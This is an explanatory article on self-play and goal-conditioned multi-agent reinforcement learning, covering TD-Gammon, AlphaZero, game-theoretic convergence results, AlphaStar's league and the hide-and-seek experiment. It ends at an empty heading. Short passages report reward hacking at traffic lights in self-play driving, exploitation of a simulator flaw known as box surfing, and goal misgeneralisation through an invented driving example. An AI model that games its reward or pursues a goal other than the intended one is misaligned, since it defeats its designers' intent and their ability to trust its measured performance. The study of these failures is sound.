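# Self-play and goal-conditioned training in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what emergent behaviour can and cannot be trusted to do

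## What are self-play and goal-conditioned training?

Self-play and goal-conditioned training are two methods of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical reward. In self-play, the program, called an agent, trains by playing with or against current or past copies of itself. In goal-conditioned training, the agent takes a goal as an extra input and learns to reach whichever goal it receives. Self-play produced the strongest backgammon, chess and Go programs of their day, and several groups now use it to train cars in simulated traffic. Both methods produce strategies that nobody wrote into the reward. Some of these strategies have improved on the habits of human experts, while others work only among copies of the same agent. A developer has to find out which kind an agent has learned, usually before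 it has interacted with anything other than copies of itself.

### Several agents in one environment

With a single agent, the environment starts in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and is usually a neural network. An observation can contain less than the full state. For example, a poker player can't see the other players' cards. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

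For several agents, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, use a model called the partially observable Markov game. It consists of $n$ agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, a reward function for each agent, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions taken together. ("Markov" means that the current state is enough for this, without the earlier history.) At each step every agent receives its own observation and picks an action, the environment moves on, and every agent collects its own reward. Agent $i$ is to maximise

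$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right]$$

This objective has the same form as a single agent's, but the transitions depend on every agent's actions. $J_i$ therefore depends on every agent's policy, and we can only say how good a policy is against a given set of other players.

Games differ in how the players' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as when two friends play poker for pocket money. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, as when two people carrying a sofa downstairs succeed or fail together. In a general-sum game, interests may partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two drivers merging into one lane both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. Strictly speaking, any game that is not zero-sum is general-sum, including common-payoff games, but the literature usually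 treats full cooperation separately. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023), for instance, divides settings into adversarial, cooperative and mixed.

Two ideas from game theory recur throughout the field. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a fixed set of other policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing its own policy alone. A game can have many equilibria. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria. An arbitrary but shared way of coordinating, such as driving on the left, is called a convention.

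### The self-play loop

In self-play, an agent trains with versions of itself as the other players. The training program runs games in which every player is a copy of the current policy. It then updates the network to make moves that led to good outcomes more likely, replaces the copies with the updated version, and starts again. Zhang and colleagues describe a more general scheme, in which the program keeps a population of earlier policies and a rule for drawing opponents from it. Playing only the newest copy is one of many possible rules.

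Self-play is attractive because the opponents always have about the right strength. A chess beginner who plays only grandmasters loses whatever they try, so the results give almost no information about which moves were better. The same is true if they play only opponents they always beat. A policy playing a copy of itself wins roughly half the time, so small improvements show up in the score. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on simulated driving, describes this as an automatic curriculum, because the traffic improves along with the policy and nobody has to design harder situations by hand.

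*CounterPlay* (2026), another driving paper, points out that one policy typically controls every agent in the scene, so the training conditions change along with the learned behaviour. The drawback is that the agent practises only against behaviour its copies produce. For example, if no copy ever drives like an impatient taxi driver, the agent never learns to handle one.

### From TD-Gammon to AlphaZero

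The classic early success is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that scored every legal move for whichever side was to play and chose the one with the highest score. After each move, the learning rule shifted the network's estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The network started with random weights, so its early play was random too, and games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60.

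Within a few thousand games of self-play, TD-Gammon's networks had learned to hit exposed checkers and to play safe. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the raw board position matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Later versions also received Neurogammon's hand-crafted board features as input and came close to the best humans. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years experts had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. The program's analysis favoured splitting the back checkers instead, and within a few years slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

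Tesauro attributed part of this success to the dice, which push the game into varied positions whether or not the players seek them out. He warned that without such randomness, a program training against itself might explore only a narrow part of the game and settle on a "horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

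DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it combines a network with a search procedure. For each position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The search uses both to explore promising continuations, and returns better move probabilities than the network's own. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and its estimate towards the game's actual outcome (+1, 0 or −1). As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better targets to learn from. Because these games have no dice, AlphaZero adds random noise to the search's starting probabilities, which provides some of the exploration that dice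 provided for TD-Gammon.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, generated its training games with its best version so far, and a new version replaced it only after winning 55% of games against it. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generated games with its latest weights. With 5,000 specialised chips producing games, it overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's programmers, objected that the match settings handicapped the engine, but AlphaZero won a 1,000-game rematch under tournament conditions with 155 wins and 6 losses.

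AlphaZero's generality lies in its training method. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### A policy that takes its goal as an input

AlphaZero's networks are trained with a reward that fixes a single goal, a good result in the game. Researchers write such a policy as $\pi(a \mid o)$, the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal $g$ as input. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) writes it as $\pi(a \mid o, g)$ and traces the idea to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. The reward also depends on the goal. In a common set-up, used in *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent earns 0 until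 its distance to the goal falls below a small threshold $\epsilon$, when it earns 1 and the episode ends.

A warehouse robot rewarded only for reaching shelf 12 needs new training, or a second network, to deliver to shelf 40. A goal-conditioned robot is given the shelf as an input, so the same network handles both. Early systems trained a separate policy for each goal and shared the data among them, according to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020); a single network for all goals came later. Sharing data helps because a failed trip to one shelf often shows how to reach another. The network receives each goal as a string of numbers, whose meaning comes entirely from the situations in which training paired them with reward.

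The two methods are easy to combine. Suppose one network drives all twenty cars in a simulated town, and each car receives its own destination as an input. The training is self-play because every car runs the same policy, and it is goal-conditioned because that policy is given a destination for each car. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a similar real system. One policy controls all the vehicles, and each vehicle's goal is the position where a recorded human driver ended up. The training program also draws random weights for the terms of each car's reward and passes them to the policy as an additional observation. This "reward conditioning" is similar to goal conditioning, but the extra input specifies how much weight the policy should give to, for example, comfort relative to progress. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play driving system, used the same technique, and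 *CounterPlay* credits it with letting one policy drive cautiously or assertively on demand.

### Emergent behaviour

Behaviour is emergent if nobody demonstrated it to the agent or named it in the agent's reward or goal. Examples include TD-Gammon's opening move and the twelve most popular human chess openings, which AlphaZero found for itself during training.

On this definition, the same behaviour can be emergent in one agent and specified in another. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares driving policies trained on two rewards. The simple one covers only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and the complex one adds terms such as comfort and lane alignment. Holding a lane neatly is emergent in a car trained on the simple reward but specified in one trained on the complex reward. An observer could not tell the two apart without reading the reward function.

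Calling behaviour emergent does not imply that it is good. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) examined which traffic rules emerge from self-play. They also found reward hacking at traffic lights, where the policy collected reward in a way its designers had not intended.

### Three scores and a fourth question

Since a policy's return depends on the other players, any measurement has to name them. Write $J(\pi, \mu)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the other player follows policy $\mu$. Three quantities follow:

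- The self-play score, $J(\pi, \pi)$, is how well the policy does when the other players are copies of it.
- The cross-play score is the average of $J(\pi, \mu)$ over partners or opponents $\mu$ trained separately from $\pi$, or over people.
- The worst-case score, $\min_\mu J(\pi, \mu)$, is how well the policy does against the opponent that is worst for it.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, the self-play score cannot measure strength. The two copies' returns must be equal and add up to zero, so each is zero however strong the agent is. This is why Silver and colleagues tracked AlphaZero's progress with games between different players. In cooperative and mixed games, the self-play score does vary, and it is the easiest of the three scores to obtain because training already produces it.

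An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. Two self-driving cars approach each other on a narrow road without markings, in a country where people keep right. Each entry is the number of trips out of 100 in which the tested car reaches its passenger's destination on time and without a collision. The cross-play score here averages the columns for the other firm's car and the human driver, and the worst-case score is the lowest of the four results.

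| Policy | With a copy (self-play) | With another firm's car | With a human driver | With a driver who tries to block it | Cross-play | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always keeps left | 99 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| B: stops until the other car has passed | 3 | 90 | 94 | 20 | 92 | 3 |
| C: turns off and takes a longer road | 62 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 60 | 58 |
| D: passes skilfully, then follows the widest road | 90 | 88 | 86 | 70 | 87 | 70 |

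Policy A has the best self-play score because its copies share its convention, but most human drivers do not. Policy B is excellent with unfamiliar partners but does worst with a copy of itself, because the two sit facing each other until time runs out. Policy C never does especially well, but hardly any partner can lower its score much.

If the minimum covers every possible $\mu$, the other two scores cannot fall below it, but this bound has limited use. In a cooperative task, some partner can nearly always ruin the result (by putting down the sofa and leaving), so the worst-case score is low for every policy. Testers also cannot try every $\mu$, so the worst result they find is only an upper bound on the true minimum. AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, for example, measured $J(\pi, \mu)$ for a single $\mu$.

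Policy A is only slightly exaggerated. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained agents on the cooperative card game Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25. Agents trained with one standard method averaged 23.97 points with the partner from their own training run and 2.52 with partners from other runs of the same method.

The fourth question is whether the agent pursues the intended goal at all. A developer looking only at the numbers would probably pick policy D. But suppose the widest road in the test town leads to every destination on the list, and D has learned to follow wide roads and ignore its destination input. In the next town, where the widest road runs to the harbour, D will skilfully carry its passengers there, wherever they asked to go. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues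 a different goal from the intended one. Adding more opponents to the test would not have exposed the problem, because both goals produce the same trips in that town.

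## What does game theory guarantee about self-play?

Testers cannot try every opponent, but for two-player zero-sum games, game theory shows the highest achievable worst-case score and which training procedures reach it. Most deep self-play systems follow those procedures only loosely, and most of the guarantee disappears when the players' interests partly align.

### The minimax theorem

Write the game as a table $A$, with a row for each policy of player 1 and a column for each policy of player 2. The entry $A_{ij}$ is what player 1 wins and player 2 loses. Both players may randomise. If player 1 picks rows with probabilities $p$ and player 2 picks columns with probabilities $q$, player 1 expects to win $p^\top A q$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

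$$\max_p \min_q \; p^\top A q \;=\; \min_q \max_p \; p^\top A q \;=\; v$$

On the left, player 1 announces $p$ first and player 2 picks the most damaging reply. In the middle, player 2 announces first. With randomness, player 1 can secure the same amount $v$, the value of the game, whoever announces first. Without randomness, announcing first would be a handicap, since anybody who announces "rock" loses to paper.

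Let $p^*$ be a mix that attains the maximum on the left. Then $p^{*\top} A q \ge v$ for every $q$. This holds even against an opponent trained specifically to beat $p^*$, or one who has read the policy's code but cannot predict its random draws. Player 2 likewise has a mix $q^*$ such that $p^\top A q^* \le v$ for every $p$, and together $p^*$ and $q^*$ form a Nash equilibrium. Because each guarantee holds whatever the other player does, $p^*$ from one training run and $q^*$ from another also form an equilibrium.

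The theorem guarantees safety, but not the largest possible win against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each hand at random with equal probability breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, whereas a player who always picks paper would win every round.

### Measuring exploitability

The exploitability of $p$ is the amount a best-responding opponent gains compared with perfect play:

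$$\text{expl}(p) = v - \min_q \; p^\top A q$$

In a symmetric game $v$ is zero, so exploitability is the worst-case score with its sign reversed. Adding the exploitability of both players gives the duality gap, in which $v$ cancels:

$$\text{Gap}(p,q) = \max_i \,(Aq)_i - \min_j \,(A^\top p)_j$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $(p,q)$ is an equilibrium. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a version called NashConv that also works for more players and other rewards. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies.

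In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each loses 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round on average to an opponent who always plays paper, so the exploitability is 1/4. Choosing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

Calculating exploitability requires an exact best response, which a computer can find for small games such as six-card Leduc poker. Go is too large for this, so a tester can only train an opponent and measure how much it wins. The result is a lower bound on exploitability, as in the attacks on the Go program KataGo, which a later section covers.

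### Training against the latest copy

Suppose self-play starts with a policy that always plays rock, and each new policy is a best response to the previous one. The policies then cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. Each new policy beats its predecessor in every round, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's test of winning 55% of games against the previous best. Yet every policy in the sequence has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. With smaller training steps, the policy circles the equilibrium instead of jumping between rock, paper and scissors.

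Over a full cycle, however, each action is played a third of the time on average, which is the equilibrium. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, uses this average. In each round, both players choose a best response to all of the other's past actions. In a symmetric game where both copies make the same choices, this amounts to training against all past copies with equal weight.

Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the exact sequence of moves in fictitious play for rock-paper-scissors. With ties broken in the order rock, paper, scissors, the players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. After $9k^2$ rounds, each player has chosen rock $3k^2-2k$ times, paper $3k^2$ times and scissors $3k^2+2k$ times, and a best response to this average strategy earns $2/(9k)$ per round.

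| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.222 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.002 |

In this rock-paper-scissors example, only each player's average policy over the rounds becomes safe from exploitation, while the latest policy never improves. At round 90,000, each player has just chosen scissors 599 times in a row, and any opponent can beat that policy with rock.

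Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, but her proof gives little information about how quickly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap always shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds, the rate in the table. A counterexample from 2014 relied on breaking ties in the most harmful way, but Wang built a game with ten actions per player in which the rate is only $t^{-1/3}$, with no ties after the first round. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that no single polynomial rate holds for all games. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player and a rate of $t^{-1/k}$. With 76 actions the rate is $t^{-1/8}$, so reducing the gap to a tenth takes about a hundred million times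 as many rounds.

### Why low regret is enough

A different argument covers many more learning methods and gives better speeds. A player's regret after $T$ rounds is the extra amount they would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, with the other player's choices unchanged. If the players use mixes $p_t$ and $q_t$ in round $t$, their regrets are

$$R_1 = \max_i \sum_t (Aq_t)_i - \sum_t p_t^\top A q_t$$

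$$R_2 = \sum_t p_t^\top A q_t - \min_j \sum_t (A^\top p_t)_j$$

Player 1's winnings are player 2's losses, so the same sum appears in both lines with opposite signs. Add the lines, divide by $T$, and write $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ for the average mixes:

$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{T} = \max_i\,(A\bar q)_i - \min_j\,(A^\top \bar p)_j = \text{Gap}(\bar p, \bar q)$$

If neither player's average regret exceeds 0.01, no opponent can gain more than 0.02 per round against either average policy. The proof depends only on the players' regret, not on how they learned.

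Fictitious play does not guarantee low regret against every opponent, because one who knows its rule can predict its next move and beat it every time. Softer methods such as Hedge do give this guarantee. Hedge gives more probability to actions with a better record but never puts all of it on the best one so far. With $n$ actions, payoffs between −1 and 1 and a suitable step size, its average regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{2\ln n / T}$, whatever the opponent does. For 76 actions, fewer than 90,000 rounds bring this bound below 0.01. The very slow rates are therefore due to fictitious play, not to learning in zero-sum games generally.

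### What deep self-play leaves out

Neural networks trained by self-play violate the conditions of these proofs in several ways. Training usually finds a policy that does somewhat better against the current opponents but is not an exact best response, and nobody can measure the shortfall without knowing the best response. If each player's average regret stays at 0.1, the gap can be as large as 0.2.

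The proofs also concern the average policy, while developers usually deploy the last network. Averaging the weights of many networks does not average their behaviour, so Johannes Heinrich and David Silver's neural fictitious self-play trains another network to imitate the agent's past play. This difference matters less in chess and Go than in poker, because both players see the whole board and an unexploitable policy therefore exists that uses no randomness, although self-play may not find it.

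Regret compares a policy with every alternative, including those the agent has never tried. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper on DeepMind's AlphaStar agent, gives an example of an alternative that is hard to discover. In StarCraft II, a strategy video game, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first when it builds aircraft, because it handles them badly. Random exploration would have to find a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps before building aircraft helped. The team therefore started AlphaStar from a network trained on human games and penalised it for drifting too far from human play.

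Finally, the table $A$ has a row for every policy, and a network cannot represent them all. Even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ deterministic policies that behave differently, according to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020). A network of limited size may be unable to represent the equilibrium, and an update that improves its play in one position can worsen it in another.

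For these reasons, no theorem discussed here bounds the exploitability of a particular trained network. The theorems therefore don't explain AlphaZero's success, and the most popular explanation is based on the structure of the games.

### When does beating the last copy mean progress?

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls a game transitive if every policy $x$ has a rating $f(x)$ and its result against $y$ is $f(x) - f(y)$. In such a game, a policy that beats the latest copy also beats everything the latest copy beats, so self-play makes steady progress. In a cyclic game, each policy's wins and losses cancel out over all opponents, as in rock-paper-scissors. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

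Most real games combine differences in skill with cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose rock-paper-scissors players also have a skill level, and the payoff is the difference in skill, plus 1 for a winning hand or minus 1 for a losing one. If each new copy counters its predecessor's hand and gains 0.1 in skill, a rock player two generations after a paper player is 0.2 more skilful but still loses to it by 0.8. After eleven generations the skill difference is 1.1, which is enough to win whatever the hands. Self-play therefore produces better players in this game, even though each copy loses to some of its recent ancestors.

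Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on two games with a large cyclic part, Colonel Blotto and differentiable Lotto. In Blotto, two players each divide ten coins among three areas, and the player with more coins in an area wins it. Differentiable Lotto is a smooth variant of Blotto. Self-play did worst of the four methods in both games when judged by its final agent. When judged by all the agents it produced during training, it slightly beat two of the other methods in Blotto. Self-play had evidently produced useful strategies that later agents stopped using.

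Czarnecki and colleagues argue that games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of policies that beat each other in cycles. The top is wide at middling skill and narrow near perfect play, so there are fewer cycles among strong players. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies. In their construction, each policy uses its early stones to encode an identity number, looks up in a table which of the two players should win, and resigns if it should lose. A player trying to win would not do this, which fits the claim that the huge cycles lie well below the top.

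The evidence for the narrow top is experimental. For most of their nine games, the team created about 1,000 agents by running search programs with different depths and random seeds, then played them against each other. The groups of policies needed to cover a given skill level were largest at intermediate levels. In a simple training simulation, small populations kept cycling through the same policies, while populations above a critical size nearly always reached the strongest ones. Not every game has this shape, since in Blotto the groups kept growing with skill.

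This is reasonable evidence about typical opponents but much weaker evidence about the worst case, because the sample came from ordinary search programs (on a 3×3 board, in the case of Go), none of which had trained to defeat one particular strong agent. Even on that tiny board, the best level of play contained several styles that no single policy could replace.

### Policy-space response oracles and league training

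If the latest copy is a poor training partner, an obvious remedy is to keep the old ones. Policy-space response oracles, the method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced, organise this as a loop:

1. Play all policies found so far against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Compute a mix over these policies, for example the equilibrium of the table.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mix.
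4. Add the new policy to the population and start again.

The choice of mix determines the method. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives training against the latest copy, equal weights give fictitious play, and the equilibrium of the table gives an older method called double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, if double oracle starts with rock, it adds paper. The equilibrium of that two-policy table is pure paper, so it adds scissors next. The equilibrium of all three policies plays each a third of the time, and the loop stops because no response can beat it.

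This game has only three policies, though, and Lanctot and colleagues point out that in the worst case the loop has to list every policy in a game. Using a neural network in step 3 also makes the best responses inexact again. In their Leduc poker tests, neural fictitious self-play eventually reached lower exploitability, while policy-space response oracles won more against fixed, weaker opponents. A developer may have to choose between a policy that is hard for any opponent to exploit and one that wins more against the opponents it actually faces.

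AlphaStar's league training applies the idea on a large scale. The league had three main agents, one for each of StarCraft's playable races. They trained partly against themselves and partly against the past players that beat them most often. Three "main exploiters" trained only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. Six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Periodic resets to the network trained on human games kept the exploiters from all converging on the same style. Over 44 days, the league accumulated almost 900 players.

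In smaller experiments by Vinyals and colleagues, a league of main agents alone reached an internal rating of 1,540, and adding both kinds of exploiter raised it to 1,824. Agents trained by plain self-play also reached a high rating but forgot more. Their lowest win rate against their own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for agents trained on a mixture of self-play and past opponents.

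AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. This is a cross-play score from games played under anonymous accounts against opponents chosen by the matchmaking system. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure whether somebody could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. The exploiters search for the worst case during training and can find weaknesses, but they cannot prove that none remain.

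### Left or right: where the guarantee ends

Two drivers approach each other on a road without markings. Each keeps left or right, and both earn 1 if they pass and 0 if they block each other.

| | Driver 2 keeps left | Driver 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver 1 keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both cars choosing left and both choosing right are equally good equilibria. If self-play starts with a policy that chooses left 51% of the time, left is the better response, so training pushes the policy to 100% left, where its self-play score is a perfect 1. A run that starts at 49% left ends at 100% right. If each outcome is equally likely, cars from two separate runs block each other half the time, so the average cross-play score is 1/2.

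Both runs reached an exact equilibrium, with a NashConv of zero. In a zero-sum game, strategies taken from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when combined, and an opponent who departs from equilibrium cannot hurt a player who stays there. Neither property holds here, since an oncoming driver who switches sides hurts both drivers. The safest policy is to pick a side by coin toss, which lets the drivers pass safely half the time whatever the other driver does, but self-play trains away from it because copies with a shared bias score higher. Training against a population does not solve this. If the first policy in the loop is a coin toss, left and right are equally good responses, so chance picks one and every later best response repeats it. The lever game, in a later section, extends this problem to more than two options.

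Lanctot and colleagues measured a similar effect in laser tag, where agents with a limited field of view score a point by hitting an opponent twice with a light beam. They trained pairs of agents in several runs that differed only in the random seed, then swapped partners between runs. Average reward fell by 34% on the smallest map and by 72% on the largest. In an apple-gathering game that needed no coordination, it fell by only 0.3%. Training against a population cut the laser-tag losses to between 5% and 15%, so training with more varied partners helps when agents have over-adapted to one partner's habits.

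One equilibrium can also be worse for every player than another. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) gives the example of the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a rabbit alone. If both hunt rabbits, they are in equilibrium, because neither can catch the stag by switching alone, but they get only a fraction of what they would have got by hunting the stag together.

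In some other games, learning never settles. Lloyd Shapley found a two-player game with three actions each in which fictitious play fails to converge, one of several counterexamples that *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) lists. Fictitious play does converge in games with identical payoffs, such as the driving game, but *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that convergence in the wider class they belong to can take exponentially long. Even when the averages converge, the players may fail to coordinate. Suppose one driver starts on the left and the other on the right. Each responds to what the other just did, so they swap sides and block each other again. Each driver has now used both sides equally, and if both break the tie by returning to their original side, the pattern repeats. The averages converge to an equilibrium in which each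 driver chooses a side by an independent coin toss, but the drivers block each other every time.

The guarantee also fails when players are added, even if the rewards still sum to zero. For example, the driving game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has no choices and whose reward is minus the drivers' total, but the drivers still face exactly the same problem.

### What no-regret learning still gives

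Low regret remains useful in these games, but it leads to a weaker result called a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions, from which no player gains by ignoring it and committing to one fixed action. For every player $i$ and every fixed action $a_i'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big]$$

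where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $a_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's actions. If all players' average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, the record of their joint play satisfies this inequality to within $\varepsilon$, directly from the definition of regret. The result holds for any number of players and any rewards. It is also much easier to reach than a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known outside special classes such as two-player zero-sum games.

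Suppose both drivers keep left on odd days and right on even days. They always pass, while a driver who always kept left would pass only half the time, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Averaging each driver's behaviour separately, as in the zero-sum proof, gives two independent coin tosses, and the drivers then pass only half the time. Separate averages are safe in a two-player zero-sum game because the two regrets add up to the gap. Here the payoffs don't cancel, and separate averaging loses the coordination, which exists only in the joint record of both drivers' choices.

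The result therefore covers only players who learned together, not newcomers. DiGiovanni and Zell set separate requirements for an algorithm to play well with copies of itself, play well against other types of player, and guarantee itself a minimum payoff. Most algorithms proven to meet the first two "propose, then adapt". They begin with a plan that copies will recognise, and switch if the other player does not follow it. This takes repeated meetings, so two cars that meet only once on a narrow road could not adapt this way. Even when players meet repeatedly, DiGiovanni and Zell found almost no guarantees on how much they lose while adapting.

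## How does competition produce strategies nobody designed?

Developers can use game theory to describe where self-play can end up, but not to predict which skills the agents will learn along the way. Many of these skills appear because each player is part of the other's environment. When one side learns something new, the other side's old habits stop working, and behaviour that used to be a waste of time becomes useful.

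### How an autocurriculum works

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks in which each one prepares the learner for the next. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) call the sequence an autocurriculum if the learners generate it themselves by adapting to one another. Their example is a one-player version of Go, in which the player tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns the puzzle into Go.

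Suppose two teams play hide-and-seek in a yard with boxes and a ramp. The table gives invented figures for the percentage of time the seekers can see a hider.

| | Hiders run away | Hiders build a shelter | Hiders lock the ramp away, then build a shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seekers chase** | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| **Seekers fetch the ramp** | 45 | 50 | 3 |

While the hiders only run, fetching the ramp loses the seekers 15 points, so training discourages it. Once the hiders build shelters, fetching the ramp gains the seekers 45 points, and training reinforces it. The hiders can then cut their exposure from 50 to 3 by locking the ramp away first, which would have been pointless before. The reward function and the learning rule stay the same throughout, and only the other team's policy changes.

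Leibo and colleagues use the term "exploration by exploitation" for this process, in which an agent needs no bonus for trying new things because following the reward leads it into new situations whenever the other side changes. They also distinguish choosing a strategy from carrying it out. In hide-and-seek, the seekers have to learn both that getting into the shelter earns reward and which sequence of movements brings a ramp to the wall. Competition makes that sequence valuable, but the agents still have to find it by trial and error, which can take millions of games.

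An autocurriculum can also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, but an agent that drops an old strategy may instead have found a better one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind describes how AlphaGo Zero discovered the corner sequences that human Go players use, and later replaced some of them with its own sequences, which top players now study. A developer can test whether an agent has outgrown a strategy or forgotten how to counter it by playing the agent against its old versions.

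### The hide-and-seek experiment

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) ran what is probably the best-known experiment of this kind at OpenAI, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. The agents were spheres that could move, grab an object in front of them, and lock it in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each agent saw whatever lay in a 135-degree cone in front of it, unless something blocked the view.

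Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything. At every later step, each hider earned 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and each seeker earned the opposite. Agents that strayed too far outside the play area lost 10. Agents got no direct reward for using boxes or ramps, so every use of them was emergent. One network controlled all the agents, although each acted only on its own observations.

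The strategies appeared in this order, with approximate running totals:

| Strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase, hiders run | Early in training |
| Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter | 25 million |
| Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building | 110 million |
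| Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes as well before building | Later still |

The totals are rough. In a separate measurement with the default settings, the agents needed 132 million games, or 34 hours, to reach the ramp-locking stage.

Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to end the sequence. They had overlooked what they later called box surfing, in which an agent stands on a box, grips it and pushes itself along. This works because the simulator applies the force whether or not the agent is touching the ground. The hiders responded by dividing up the work of locking boxes. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a hider playing alone, and teams of three locked 36% more. The hiders' reward kept falling anyway, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock everything.

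The progression also depended on variety and scale. The agents went through all six stages when walls were placed randomly, but only four when there were no walls. With no walls and one agent per team, they reached only two stages, and the hiders carried boxes around as shields. Agents that trained on much smaller batches of experience never learned to lock the ramps.

### Did the skills transfer?

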